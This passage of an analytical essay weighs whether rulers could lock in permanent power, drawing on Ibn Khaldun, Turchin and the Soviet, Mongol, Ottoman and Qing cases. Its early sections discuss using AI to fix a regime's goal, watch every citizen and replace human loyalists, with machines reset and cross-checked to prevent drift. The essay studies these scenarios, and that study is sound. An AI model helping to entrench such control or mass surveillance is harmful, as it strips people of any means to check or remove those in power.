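Evidence also suggests that a ruler's death is less dangerous to his regime than Caplan's argument implies. *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016), a news report on research by Frantz and Kendall-Taylor, covers all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. In 87% of cases, the regime remained intact through the following year. In *When Dictators Die*, Kendall-Taylor concludes that most changes of leader create openings for a change of regime, but that death in office does not. A ruler who dies in office has usually beaten his rivals already, so his regime was probably strong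 to begin with. A year is also a short period to judge by, since Khrushchev waited three years after Stalin's death before denouncing him.

If an ageless ruler has a 2% chance of losing power each year, he will last fifty years on average, and his chance of lasting a thousand years is about two in a billion. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, he would have to get the yearly risk below one in 1.4 million. Ending ageing would therefore do little by itself to make his rule permanent, and the argument for lock-in also depends on nearly every other risk disappearing.

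### Keeping a goal unchanged

A ruler who expects to die could leave his goal to a machine. Computers can keep several copies of the same data, compare them, and correct any copy that differs from the rest. If there are three copies, and each digit in each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of going wrong between checks, an error survives only if the same digit goes wrong in two copies between checks. The chance of that is about three in a trillion. If the copies are also far apart, only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

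Even if a goal were stored perfectly, there could still be disputes about what its words mean, as there are with old constitutions. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest storing the goal as a mind, which could be an AI or a digital copy of a human brain. In a hard case, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original mind, explain the situation and ask for a ruling. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

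Whoever explains the situation could slant the answer, so the institution could start many copies, give each a different summary of the facts, and have them discuss the case. Machines that work for a long time would need other precautions, because learning might change their goals. The institution could reset them often and have less experienced copies check their work. If a particular argument kept changing the machines' views, it could keep them away from that argument or even stop all philosophical inquiry, though Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would go so far. They think it more likely than not that an institution could remove nearly all the internal drift it wanted to, but admit they cannot rule out every source.

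All of this depends on first solving a problem they describe as still open: how to build AI that reliably has the goals its makers intend. But they argue that lock-in requires solving only an easier version. The AI would not have to be much cleverer than people, and a dominant institution could take as long as it liked to test the AI, because it could stop anyone else from using a more dangerous kind.

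### Machines in place of loyal supporters

In Ibn Khaldun's theory, solidarity matters because a ruler needs people who will fight for him. Even dictators rely on others to keep their power, as Forethought's report on coups points out. If machines did all the essential work, the rest of the population could no longer bring a regime down by going on strike or refusing to shoot. They would have to attack it, and the machines could watch for that.

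Finnveden and colleagues consider the cost of assigning an AI watcher to every person on Earth. In 2022, computing power that probably equalled or exceeded a human brain's rented for about $10 an hour, so watching one person day and night would have cost nearly $90,000 a year. But they report that computing has become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade, and even at the slowest rate the annual price would fall to about $2,400 after twenty years. They doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone, because it would mainly have to stop people from building weapons that could destroy it and from leaving to start a rival power elsewhere in space.

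MacAskill thinks a future dictator might not need surveillance. Most new beings would probably be AIs, and their makers could choose what the AIs want, so a dictator could fill the world with subjects who sincerely approve of him.

This is a good argument that outsiders could not overthrow the regime, and Ibn Khaldun accepted that a decayed dynasty can survive when nobody attacks it. The argument is much weaker when the plotter is one of the commanders. A machine that takes orders from nine people might not report one of them to the others unless all nine have told it to and none of them can cancel the instruction. The machines would also remove a reason for the nine to tolerate each other, because members of a ruling group have until now needed one another against everyone else.

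Copying people would not solve this problem. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could come into conflict as each pursued its own happiness. If Stalin wanted above all to be in charge, each copy would want that position for itself.

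### Rivals outside the group

Holden Karnofsky, who at the time helped run the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy, argued that this may be the most important century in history, partly because of lock-in. He later named lock-in as one of the weaker points in his case, in *Weak point in “most important century”*. He thinks technology could largely get rid of ageing, the turnover of generations, natural disasters and the difficulty of keeping track of a large society, but he is less sure about competition between societies. Other countries could still attack a government that had complete control at home, an objection the economist Robin Hanson had raised.

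Karnofsky replies that whoever automates research first, even by a few months, might gain a lead equivalent to several centuries and end the competition by winning it. He also suggests that the major powers might divide up the galaxy and promise to leave each other alone, or that settlements in space might turn out to be easier to defend than to attack. If none of this happens, he thinks competition could still make the future predictable, because the most aggressive and hard-working beings would end up with most of the galaxy.

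In Turchin's model of empires, solidarity grows near a hostile frontier and declines far from one. If real ruling groups behave similarly, defeating their last enemy would make lock-in possible but also weaken the solidarity they need to agree on what to lock in.

### Whether secure rulers would behave better

Some people who write about AI risk expect secure power to improve whoever holds it. They argue that past rulers did much of their harm because they wanted other people's land and labour and feared rivals who might kill them and their families. Their officials also lied to them, and some of the worst famines under dictators came from bad management that nobody dared to report. The commander of an obedient superintelligence would have no use for anyone's labour and could get an honest answer to any question. They argue that a person of average decency would probably become better after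 a few centuries of safety and good advice.

This is hard to test, since no ruler has ever been so secure, but MacAskill gives reasons for doubt. People who seek and win supreme power are more likely than others to be narcissistic or sadistic. Moral progress also often depends on having to defend one's views against critics. A dictator can ignore critics, and he might not think to ask the superintelligence whether he is wrong.

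Even if the argument is right, it applies best to a single ruler with no rivals. Its supporters agree that competition for power makes people worse, and a committee member who could lose everything to a colleague is still competing. She might become kinder if she knew that nobody could ever remove her, but to guarantee this, the founders would have to give the superintelligence an instruction that none of them could withdraw.

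### A fixed goal or continuing obedience

A machine with a fixed goal and a machine that obeys its commanders could be equally loyal and equally hard for outsiders to defeat, but they would affect the commanders' heirs very differently.

Suppose nine founders tell a superintelligence to keep Siberia as a nature reserve forever and to ignore any later order about it. Their grandchildren may disagree bitterly about Siberia, but none of them gains anything by winning the argument, because the superintelligence will keep the reserve anyway. If the founders instead tell it to do whatever a majority of the nine commanders wants, the grandchildren who want to build on Siberia need five votes and have a strong reason to seek them.

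Finnveden and colleagues recognise the distinction. They mention institutions whose values certain people can decide to change, and call them "stable in the face of everything but those people's decisions". This closely describes an obedient superintelligence. It would protect its commanders from rebels and accidents, but if they fought among themselves, it would obey whoever won.

There is a useful arrangement in between, in which the founders fix the rules for giving orders and leave the orders themselves open.

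| What the founders fix | What later commanders decide | What they can still fight over |
|---|---|---|
| A goal, with no further orders | Nothing that affects the goal | Whatever the goal leaves open |
| A constitution for giving orders | Anything the constitution allows | Votes, appointments and amendments |
| Only that the machine obeys whoever is in command | Anything | Everything, including who is in command |

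MacAskill describes a version of the constitution that all military and police machines would obey. They would consult a central AGI when the constitution's meaning was unclear, and stop anyone from building armed machines that did not obey it. This would solve a problem that human succession rules have always had, which is that people with enough power can override them. A Saudi king can reverse the succession law by decree, and China abolished the term limit on its presidency. If the machines enforced a succession rule, no commander could break it by having more soldiers.

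Factions could still form under such a constitution. Members could trade votes, fill vacancies with their friends, or control what their colleagues read, as the executives do in the fictional Oversight Council. But they could not settle matters by force, so the result might look like politics in a stable democracy, where parties quarrel constantly and very rarely go to war. The founders would also have to decide whether their successors may amend the constitution. Allowing amendments would let a faction with enough votes rewrite the rules in its own favour, while forbidding them would mean making decisions for people who will live thousands of years later and giving up part of the founders' own command.

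### Getting the founders to agree

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that almost nobody may be willing to build an institution whose goal they could not change later. They also expect disagreement among the people involved to be a significantly larger obstacle than cost.

They suggest, more speculatively, that the same technology could make agreement easier. Two parties who do not trust each other could build an AI whose goal is to uphold their bargain and give it weapons to enforce the terms. MacAskill proposes similar treaties between countries that would let each side check that the other's military machines follow the treaty. The founding commanders of a single superintelligence would have an easier job, since they would have only one system to check.

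This solves the problem of cheating, but the parties still have to agree on terms, which is harder when the bargain is permanent. A party that gets poor terms in an ordinary agreement can hope to renegotiate in ten years. If the terms will last forever, every party has more reason to hold out for better ones.

The founders could secure lasting power in stages rather than all at once. MacAskill uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" for a process in which leaders secure their power for ten years, use those years to secure it for another twenty, then for another forty, and so on. Whether this works depends on how fast their risk of losing power falls. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, they have about an 81% chance of never losing power. If it stays at 10% in every period, they will eventually lose power, though they have about a one-in-six chance of lasting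 more than a million years.

Karnofsky adds that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because a society can choose it at any point but may never be able to undo it. This is a fair point, but a group that keeps making decisions together also has more time to fall out. If nine founders have a 1% chance each year of agreeing on a permanent goal and a 2% chance of breaking up, they will agree first in only about a third of cases. Even if they break up, the winner of the fight that follows could fix a goal of his own with nobody left to object, which would end the cycle.

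### Rivals who do not die

A founder who does not age leaves no vacancy for heirs to fight over. This would help a committee like the one Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin modelled, in which a single death can set off a round of expulsions. But people of the same generation can also quarrel. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz recount that Khrushchev's rivals tried to remove him in 1957 and that his colleagues succeeded in 1964. Most of these men, like Khrushchev, had risen under Stalin. Ibn Khaldun also thought that, as early as the first reign, a ruler might turn on the relatives who had helped him.

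Long life could make some rivalries worse. A young heir such as Juan Carlos can wait for an old ruler to die. The deputy of an ageless ruler might wait for ever, so he would have to give up his ambition or act on it, and the ruler would know this. Newcomers would be in a similar position, since nobody could get a seat on a full committee unless somebody else lost one.

An ageless founder might prefer to hand over the daily work and keep the final say. Nursultan Nazarbayev tried this in Kazakhstan. In 2019, after 29 years in power, he gave the presidency to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, and stayed on as chairman of the Security Council. In January 2022, during large protests, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested powerful people linked to him. A founder who alone could command a superintelligence could not lose control of it this way, but one who had authorised a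 successor to give it orders might.

Founders who live for centuries may also come to want different things, even if they once agreed about everything. Finnveden and colleagues note that human values change with age, social pressure, new information and new arguments.

Founders who could edit their own minds might try to prevent this. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to choose their own preferences precisely, and gives the example of a political extremist who makes his loyalty to his party irrevocable. The founders could make their loyalty to each other irrevocable too, and could probably choose their children's preferences. Their solidarity would then no longer depend on shared danger or the memory of it. But each founder would want proof that the others had made the change, since anyone who secretly skipped it would have eight colleagues who could never turn against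 him. A founder who can choose his children's preferences may also make them more loyal to him than to the group.

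## Do ruling groups lose cohesion as they age?

Ibn Khaldun argued that shared danger makes people loyal to one another, that this loyalty fades once the danger has gone, and that ruling groups break up as a result. Each claim could be true without the others. Researchers now have decent evidence on how shared danger affects loyalty, but much less on whether loyalty fades from one generation to the next, partly because few modern regimes have lasted long enough to show it.

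### Cooperation after war

Between 1991 and 2002, a civil war in Sierra Leone killed more than 50,000 civilians and drove nearly half the population from their homes. A few years later, researchers surveyed over 10,000 households. People whose families had suffered violence were 6.5 percentage points more likely than others to attend community meetings, and were also more likely to help with jobs such as maintaining local roads. Another team asked people to divide rewards between themselves and an anonymous partner. Victims of violence were less selfish than other people by 23 percentage points when the partner came from their own village, but there was no comparable difference when the partner came from a distant village.

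*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016) pooled 16 studies of this kind from Uganda, Burundi, Nepal, Israel and elsewhere. Exposure to violence raised people's scores on a combined index of cooperation by 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. In experimental games with members of their own group, the effect was 0.24 to 0.25 standard deviations, enough to move the same person to about the 60th percentile. With outsiders it was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. Ibn Khaldun would have expected a difference between insiders and outsiders, though perhaps with larger effects.

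It is less clear that the effect comes from sharing the danger. A study of crime victims in 70 countries found effects at least as large as those of war, though most people who are robbed or attacked do not share the experience with their neighbours. The pooled studies also found no change in how much people said they trusted others. They compare victims with non-victims in the same country, so they cannot show how war affects a whole society. If a war made everyone less cooperative but affected its victims slightly less, the comparison would give the same result.

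The civil war of 1992–97 in Tajikistan, in which neighbours often fought each other, seems to have had a different effect. In an experimental game played thirteen years after the war, people who had suffered violence trusted others from their own village less, especially where the opposing sides had lived side by side. An outside enemy may draw a group together, but conflict within the group can leave its members suspicious of each other for a long time. Founders who won power by fighting outsiders might therefore leave a different legacy from those who won it by betraying some of their colleagues.

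In the pooled studies, the extra cooperation did not fade during the first twelve years or so after a war. Pauline Grosjean's survey of nearly 40,000 people in 35 countries, which Bauer and colleagues also describe, covers a much longer period. In 2010, respondents reported whether they, their parents or their grandparents had been hurt in a conflict as far back as the Second World War. Those with such a history were more active in community groups and political parties, though they had less trust in central government. This fits poorly with the claim that solidarity disappears within two generations, although joining a community group takes far less commitment than being willing to die for a relative.

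Whether the effect should fade depends on what causes it. A war destroys people's savings, so they may help their neighbours because they expect to need help themselves. They would then have less reason to cooperate once they prospered, much as Ibn Khaldun said of families who move from the desert to a palace. But if violence changes what people care about, they might stay cooperative for life, even if they became rich. Bauer and colleagues think the evidence does not clearly favour any of the explanations.

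### Where large empires began

Turchin makes a similar claim about whole peoples in his frontier theory. He argues that they become more united when they live beside a very different and hostile people. He tested this against European history by marking the borders between such peoples on a sequence of 19 maps and looking at where large states later arose.

Turchin later extended the idea to the rest of the world. *The Metaethnic Frontier Theory* reports that more than sixty empires between 3000 BCE and 1800 CE controlled at least a million square kilometres at their peak. Over 90% of them arose in or next to the dry belt that runs from the Sahara to the Gobi desert, where nomadic herders lived beside settled farmers. Judging by what happened to the people of conquered cities, Turchin found that genocide was about ten times as frequent in wars on these steppe frontiers as in wars between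 culturally similar groups.

A fair test of the 90% figure would also count the many peoples who lived beside the dry belt and never built an empire. The region also had horses and open ground, which make it easier to conquer a large area whether or not the conquerors are loyal to each other. In the later work, Turchin puts less weight on solidarity than on an arms race in which herders and farmers each had to form larger states to keep up with the other. A map of where empires began also cannot show whether the founders' great-grandchildren were less united than the founders.

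### Regimes born in revolution

Revolutionary governments are a better place to look for that, since their founders usually fought their way to power together. In *Revolution and Dictatorship*, Levitsky and Way (2022) argue that these governments last so long because of the enemies they make. A revolutionary party that seizes land and threatens its neighbours is likely to provoke a civil war or an invasion. Some parties lose, as the Khmer Rouge did when Vietnam drove them out after they had ruled Cambodia for less than four years. Those that survive can emerge with a united leadership, a loyal army and police force, and no organised domestic opponents.

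*Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* (Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues, 2020) compared all the authoritarian regimes that existed between 1900 and 2015. Revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average, and the others about 15, according to the foreign policy magazine Inkstick. Levitsky and Way add that every communist regime that survived into the twenty-first century began in a violent revolution. The communist governments of Poland and East Germany, which had come to power behind the Soviet army, did not survive that long.

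These figures suggest that a violent beginning helps a regime to last, but loyalty among its leaders may not be the reason. A party that has killed or exiled its opponents and controls the army can survive for decades even if its leaders hate each other. Only six of the twenty revolutionary regimes in Levitsky and Way's book developed a united leadership and loyal armed forces and also faced no organised opposition, and two of those six, the Soviet Union and Albania, still collapsed in the early 1990s. The forty-year average is also just one generation by Ibn Khaldun's reckoning, so many of the regimes behind it never had to manage without people who remembered the revolution.

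The end of the Soviet Union, taken alone, fits his account well. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took over in 1985, was the only leader of the Soviet party born after the revolution of 1917. Anderson, in *By Whose Authority?*, dates the start of the collapse to November 1988, when Estonia declared its sovereignty. In August 1991, Gorbachev's vice-president, prime minister and defence minister tried to overthrow him, and by the end of the year the Soviet Union had dissolved.

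But the founders had treated each other far worse. In 1922 the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, had seven full members. Lenin died in 1924, and Stalin gradually took control. He had three of the other five executed and sent an agent to murder a fourth, Trotsky, in Mexico. The fifth, Tomsky, shot himself when he expected to be arrested. After Stalin died in 1953, his successors executed the security chief, Beria, but after that they usually pensioned off defeated colleagues. So for about thirty years Soviet leaders were safer from one another than the founders had been, the reverse of what Ibn Khaldun would have predicted. These later leaders may have remembered the purges and wanted no more of them, which would be a kind of cohesion that came from danger inside the group.

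Yugoslavia fits his account better. Its communists won power in a guerrilla war against German occupation, led by Tito, who died in 1980. After that, the leaders of the country's republics and provinces took turns as head of a collective presidency. In January 1990 the Slovene delegates walked out of a party congress and the Croats followed. The party never recovered, and the country was at war the next year. The wartime generation had largely retired by then, so the timing roughly fits. However, each republic had its own party organisation and government, so its leaders still had a base of power if they broke with the others. Leaders without separate territories might have quarrelled just as much and stayed together.

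The Chinese and Vietnamese parties are the main counterexamples. The Chinese party's worst open split since Mao's death came in 1989, when the general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, opposed the use of martial law against protesters in Beijing. Deng Xiaoping and other elderly veterans settled the matter by removing him. Deng, the last of the revolutionary commanders to dominate the party, died in 1997, and nobody after him had that kind of authority. The party's leaders have continued to purge rivals, including Bo Xilai, the son of a famous revolutionary, but no faction has left the party or taken up arms. Vietnam's party has not split openly either, although its founding leader, Ho Chi Minh, died in 1969.

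The evidence from revolutionary regimes is therefore mixed and covers too short a time to settle much. The Soviet Union lasted 74 years, and the People's Republic of China is 77 years old. In China, the third generation, which Ibn Khaldun expected to lose the founders' cohesion, would only now be reaching the age to hold power.

### Whether old states are more fragile

Premodern states cover a much longer period, but they are a cruder measure of cohesion. If ruling groups decay, old states might be more likely to end than young ones. Statisticians check this with the hazard rate, which is the chance that a state that has reached a given age will end within the next year. If 200 states reach the age of 100 and one ends within the next year, the hazard rate at that age is 0.5%.

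According to *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse, suggests analysis* (2023), a person's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years after infancy. A restaurant wine glass's risk of breaking is probably close to constant, since a waiter is about as likely to drop an old glass as a new one.

In 2011 Samuel Arbesman found that an empire's risk of collapse does not depend on its age. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) describes his data as covering 41 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE, with a typical lifetime of about 220 years. At a constant risk, that lifetime means about 0.45% of the remaining empires would collapse each year, or a little over a third each century. Ciliberti found the same pattern in 168 empires, which lasted 298 years on average. If their risk was constant, half should have collapsed within 207 years, or 0.69 times the average lifetime, and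 the actual figure was 210.

Chinese emperors' reigns follow the same pattern. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg looked at all the reigns from 221 BCE to 1911 CE and found that half ended within ten years, half of the rest within another ten, and so on. The reigns would probably not have fitted a single rate so well if emperors late in a dynasty had been far less secure than early ones.

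Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) came to a different conclusion with more data in *The vulnerability of aging states*. In two databases, one of 324 states that existed between 2000 BCE and 1800 CE and another of 291, they found that a state's risk of ending rose steeply over about its first two centuries and then levelled off. Luke Kemp, a member of the team, writes that the pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which tend to be shorter-lived and often fall apart over the succession (*Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes*, Bangladesh Post, 2025, reprinted from the BBC).

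Some of the disagreement comes from what each researcher counted. Ciliberti treats the Roman and Byzantine empires as one, but every Chinese dynasty as a new empire. His five longest-lived cases include Elam, in ancient Iran, and the Republic of Venice. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) excludes both from the larger of the two databases because their dates, or their status as states, were too doubtful. Removing a few states that lasted a thousand years or more makes the risk at old ages look higher.

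The hazard can also stay flat even though every state weakens with age. If some states start out much sturdier than others, the flimsy ones end early. The old states are then mostly ones that started out sturdy, which may cancel out the effect of their age.

The opposite mistake is possible too. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach to Survivorship Bias in Historical Data Analysis*, suggests that the rising risk may come from the records. A state that collapsed after ten years may have left no trace for archaeologists to find, or historians may call it a rebellion instead of a state. One of the databases, Seshat, mostly samples history once a century, so a short-lived state that missed the turn of a century could easily drop out. Wand assumes that the true risk is constant and that a state that lasted *t* years has a probability of 1 − e^(−*pt*) of getting into the data, where *p* sets how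 quickly that probability rises. The number of recorded states with lifetime *t* is then proportional to

e^(−*st*) × (1 − e^(−*pt*))

where *s* is the true yearly risk. The effect is easy to see with made-up values of *s* = 0.005 and *p* = 0.01.

| Age in years | True yearly risk | Chance that a state ending at this age is in the data | Yearly risk as it appears in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 10% | 0.07% |
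| 50 | 0.5% | 39% | 0.25% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 63% | 0.36% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 86% | 0.45% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 95% | 0.48% |

The apparent risk rises steeply for two centuries and then levels off, just as Scheffer and colleagues found, even though none of these imaginary states ages. Wand's model fitted the real data almost as well as theirs on the larger database and slightly worse on Seshat. Nobody knows how many short-lived states are missing, so this doesn't refute their finding, and Wand doesn't claim that it does. But the same gaps probably affect Arbesman's and Ciliberti's lists. If so, the true risk in their data may be highest for the youngest empires, the opposite of what ageing would produce.

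Even if states become more fragile as they age, lost solidarity is only one possible cause. Scheffer and colleagues suggest environmental damage, growing complexity, inequality and institutions that take too much from the population. Kemp's essay adds conflict between elites, which would fit Goldstone's and Turchin's theories at least as well as Ibn Khaldun's. Resource's *Civilisations have a 200-year average lifespan* (2023) notes that the statistics do not show why states end. Scheffer also told the magazine that different forms of government had much the same chance of survival. This is a little surprising given the large differences between primogeniture and election in medieval Europe, but a king can lose his throne without his state ending.

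The data also combine different kinds of ending. In Kemp's database, a state's end may be a general collapse, a coup, or a change of constitution, such as Rome's from republic to empire. Only some of these involve a split in the ruling group, and a united group can still lose to a stronger invader. Ciliberti found that empires lasting less than three centuries usually stayed at their maximum size until they ended, while longer-lived ones shrank somewhat in the last fifth of their lives. He infers that the immediate cause of their end was often external, such as an invasion or a climate crisis. That would be evidence against slow decay, although a ruling group can become badly divided while its empire keeps its territory.

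A more direct test would use the ruling group's age instead of the state's and count only endings in which the group's members fought each other. Ibn Khaldun's theory predicts that such splits become much more frequent after about eighty years, but none of these studies tests this prediction.

### Chinggis Khan's grandsons

The Mongol Empire's ruling family is probably the best-known one to break up roughly on Ibn Khaldun's schedule. Chinggis Khan united the Mongol tribes in 1206 and died in 1227. His surviving sons accepted their brother Ögedei as great khan and kept conquering together.

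The grandsons were less successful at sharing power. Möngke became great khan in 1251 with the help of his cousin Batu, then killed or banished many of the relatives who had opposed him. When he died in 1259, his brothers Kublai and Ariq Böke both claimed the title and fought a four-year civil war. Another brother, Hülegü, who ruled Iran, was soon at war with Batu's brother Berke, who ruled the steppe north of the Caspian Sea. The family still ruled most of Asia, but in practice as four separate states.

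So the founder and his sons held together, and the third generation split. By then each branch of the family had its own lands and soldiers, and its members were distantly related to the other branches and had grown up far from them. This is close to what Ibn Khaldun describes, but other details do not fit. The civil war began only 54 years after the founding, less than half the 120 years he gives. The grandsons had not gone soft either, since Hülegü had captured Baghdad in 1258 and Kublai was campaigning in China when Möngke died. They also still had plenty of enemies to unite against. Southern China held out until 1279, and the Mamluks of Egypt defeated a Mongol army in 1260, the year the civil war began.

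The rival explanations fit the Mongols equally well, so this case can't help us choose between them. Chinggis had many grandsons, and only one could be great khan. There was also no fixed succession rule. An assembly of princes and commanders chose the new ruler from among Chinggis's descendants, and in 1260 two rival assemblies chose different men.

The later history of the Mongol dynasties is mixed evidence for a theory that gives each of them three or four generations. The theory fits well with Hülegü's descendants, who lost control of Iran after 1335, about eighty years after he arrived there, and with Kublai's, who lost China in 1368, a little over a century after he claimed the title of Great Khan. It fits poorly with Batu's relatives, who kept some power on the western steppe until about 1500.

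### How historians gave up on Ottoman decline

For much of the twentieth century, the Ottoman Empire seemed to be another good example. Historians described a golden age under Suleiman the Magnificent, who died in 1566, followed by more than three centuries of decay under incompetent sultans. They emphasized the janissaries, the sultan's elite infantry, who had once been strictly disciplined but had begun to marry, enrol their sons in the corps and go into business. Ibn Khaldun tells a similar story about the grandchildren of conquerors.

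Historians began to question this account in the 1970s, and specialists have now abandoned it. Janissaries were already engaging in commerce in the fifteenth century, with no obvious effect on their discipline. Ottoman armies stayed roughly level with their European rivals until the 1760s. They fell behind after a long peace on the western frontier, while the European powers learned much from fighting each other in the Seven Years' War. Turchin might see some support for his frontier theory in this, but the Ottomans had missed new methods of war, not lost their solidarity. Changes that had looked like corruption, such as replacing cavalry who lived off land grants with infantry with muskets, now look more like sensible reforms.

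The older historians knew that the empire eventually fell, so they tended to treat every earlier difficulty as the start of its decline. Historians could easily make the same mistake with more recent regimes. If the Soviet Union had survived 1991, people might now describe Gorbachev's generation as the one that renewed it.

They had also relied heavily on Ottoman officials who wrote books of advice for the sultan and complained that standards had slipped. But officials were already making the same complaints during Suleiman's reign. Mustafa Âli, one of the best-known of these writers, was bitter because he had failed to get the promotions he thought he deserved. In Turchin's terms he was a frustrated elite aspirant, and his writings are better evidence of competition for office than of fading solidarity.

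## Does a surplus of elites lead to conflict?

Mustafa Âli complained about his missed promotions for years but never rebelled. Goldstone and Turchin's theory implies that when enough people are in his position, some of them will. A proper test would require counting the people who want high positions and the positions open to them in many societies, then checking whether elites were more likely to fight each other where the surplus of candidates was largest. Nobody has done this on a large scale. Researchers have mostly forecast unrest in modern countries or studied past crises, and much of their evidence is about wages.

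### The forecast for 2020

In 2010 Turchin predicted in the journal *Nature* that the United States and western Europe would probably become less stable over the following decade. The prediction went against recent trends, and Turchin later told Time that people "had no reason to believe I wasn't crazy" (Chan, 2020). At the time of the prediction, riots had been getting rarer for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, and the psychologist Steven Pinker was about to publish a well-known book arguing that violence had declined.

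Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, checked the forecast against an international database that counts peaceful anti-government demonstrations of at least 100 people and riots in which more than 100 people use force. Purges and revolutions are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend. Demonstrations and riots became about ten times as frequent in the United States and Britain after 2010, and also increased in France, Italy and Spain. American protest was more peaceful than in the 1960s, with about five demonstrations for every riot. The data end in 2018, before the huge protests that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020.

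Turchin was right when many commentators expected the opposite. But he gave no figures, so any clear rise would have counted as a success, and unrest was so low in 2010 that it had much more room to rise than to fall. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a rise was 90% if his theory was true and 50% if it was false. Someone who gave the theory a 30% chance of being true in 2010 should then have raised this to about 44% by 2020. One forecast of this kind can't add much more support than that. The details of the American model also came out only in 2013, three years after the forecast.

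Turchin had another reason to expect trouble around 2020. American political violence had peaked around 1870, 1920 and 1970, a fifty-year pattern he calls the fathers-and-sons cycle. The idea is that people who have lived through a violent period want no more of it, while those who grow up later have no such memories. The cycle was due to peak again around 2020, but it is not part of structural-demographic theory, and Turchin and Korotayev left it out of their model. They acknowledge that the model also omits foreign influences, such as a jump in world food prices or a revolution in a similar country. Since unrest rose in five countries at once, a shared cause like the 2008 financial crisis may have contributed a lot to the increase.

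The forecast also hardly tested the claim about elites. Turchin and Korotayev had data on wages, towns, young adults, government debt and public trust, but they calculated the number of elites from wages, using the equation that later gave impossible results for Poland. The index would have risen even if low pay, debt and distrust led to protest and elites had no effect.

A demonstration against the government is also different from a split among the people who govern. America came closest to such a split in January 2021, when supporters of the defeated president stormed the Capitol to keep him in office. They were fighting over the country's highest position, but it had two main claimants, as it does in almost every presidential election.

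### Britain and Japan

Ortmans, Mazzeo and colleagues (2017) applied the same version of the model to Britain in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960*. They attribute most of the change in wages to the supply of workers and the strength of trade unions. From the 1960s, the baby boom and immigration made the workforce grow faster than the demand for it, and after 1979 Margaret Thatcher's governments weakened the unions. Ortmans and colleagues think the pressures in Britain developed much as they had in America, and they forecast more instability into the 2020s.

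The timing of British riots fits the theory poorly, though. They peaked in the early 1980s, when the decline in relative wages was just beginning, and then became rarer for about 25 years while wages continued to lag. Turchin would say that pressure can build for decades before something releases it. That may be so, but a theory that allows delays of any length is hard to disprove. England did have several days of riots in the summer of 2024, as the forecast would suggest, but the rioters mostly attacked asylum seekers and Muslims, which doesn't look like a contest for elite positions.

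Japan should provide a better test. *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan* (Orlandi and Turchin, 2025) builds an index of political stress from the 1990s to the present and projects it to 2050 under several policies. It also compares the theory's causes of unrest with those in other theories. Orlandi and Turchin plan to check the forecast in ten years. Japan is an interesting choice because its government debt is more than twice its GDP, yet it has very few riots. In a series of posts that includes *The Structural-Demographic State of Japan III* (Turchin, 2026), Turchin discusses the country's elites separately from its wages, which at least makes it possible to find one rising without the other.

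### Crises that stopped short

Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty crises that researchers have examined using the theory, from the fall of the Roman Republic to the Egyptian uprising of 2011, and conclude that the evidence supports it well. They admit that the first tests were partly circular because Goldstone had used the same cases to build the theory, but say that most of the later ones used new data. However, the list includes only crises, so it can't show whether many quiet periods also had too many elites.

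*All Crises are Unhappy in their Own Way* (2024), summarised on Peter Turchin's website, covers 168 crises that historians had suggested. Its main finding is that consequences such as civil war, epidemics and population loss did not tend to occur together, and that the researchers could not predict them from a society's size, religion or administration. Even if a surplus of elites causes a crisis, the ruling group may or may not break up.

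In *Crises Averted*, Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) accept that the theory does not predict how severe a crisis will be. They chose to study four societies that came through their crises with relatively little harm: early Republican Rome, England in the early nineteenth century, Russia under Alexander II, and the United States in the Progressive Era.

In Rome, a closed group of families called the patricians monopolised high office after the fall of the last king in 509 BCE. Over roughly the next two centuries, the city's population grew from about 30,000 to over 100,000, while its territory did not quite double. In 494 BCE a crowd of plebeians (everyone who was not a patrician) left the city and occupied a hill in protest against debt and military service. The patricians gradually made concessions. They created tribunes to speak for the plebeians, handed out land, abolished bondage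 for debt and, from 367 BCE, let rich plebeians become consuls. After 287 BCE the plebeian assembly could make law, and Rome had no major popular disturbance for more than a century.

Hoyer and colleagues think the patricians compromised because Rome was almost always at war and they needed plebeian soldiers. Conquest also provided land to give away. By 133 BCE conquest had slowed and elites were competing harder. That year a group of senators murdered the reforming tribune Tiberius Gracchus, and a century of intermittent civil war followed. A ruling group can apparently prevent a counter-elite from forming by admitting some of its potential members, but the patricians did this while they still depended on the people they admitted.

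Hoyer and colleagues acknowledge that their Roman figures are rough. They also wrongly state that an English reform of 1867 gave the vote to all male citizens. It left out many working men, who had to wait until 1918, so England calmed down after a smaller concession than they suggest.

The Qing dynasty, which ruled China from 1644 to 1912, is a better case for the theory, because the state fixed the number of official posts. According to the summary of a 2023 study on Peter Turchin's website, the population grew fourfold while the number of elite positions stagnated. If the same proportion of people wanted those positions, each one would have had about four times as many candidates. Hong Xiuquan had failed the civil service examinations several times before he led the Taiping Rebellion of 1850–64, one of the deadliest wars in history. But many others who failed the examinations went home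 to teach and did not rebel.

| Research | Main evidence | Where the elite numbers come from |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2010 forecast | Wages, debt, public trust, protests | Calculated from wages |
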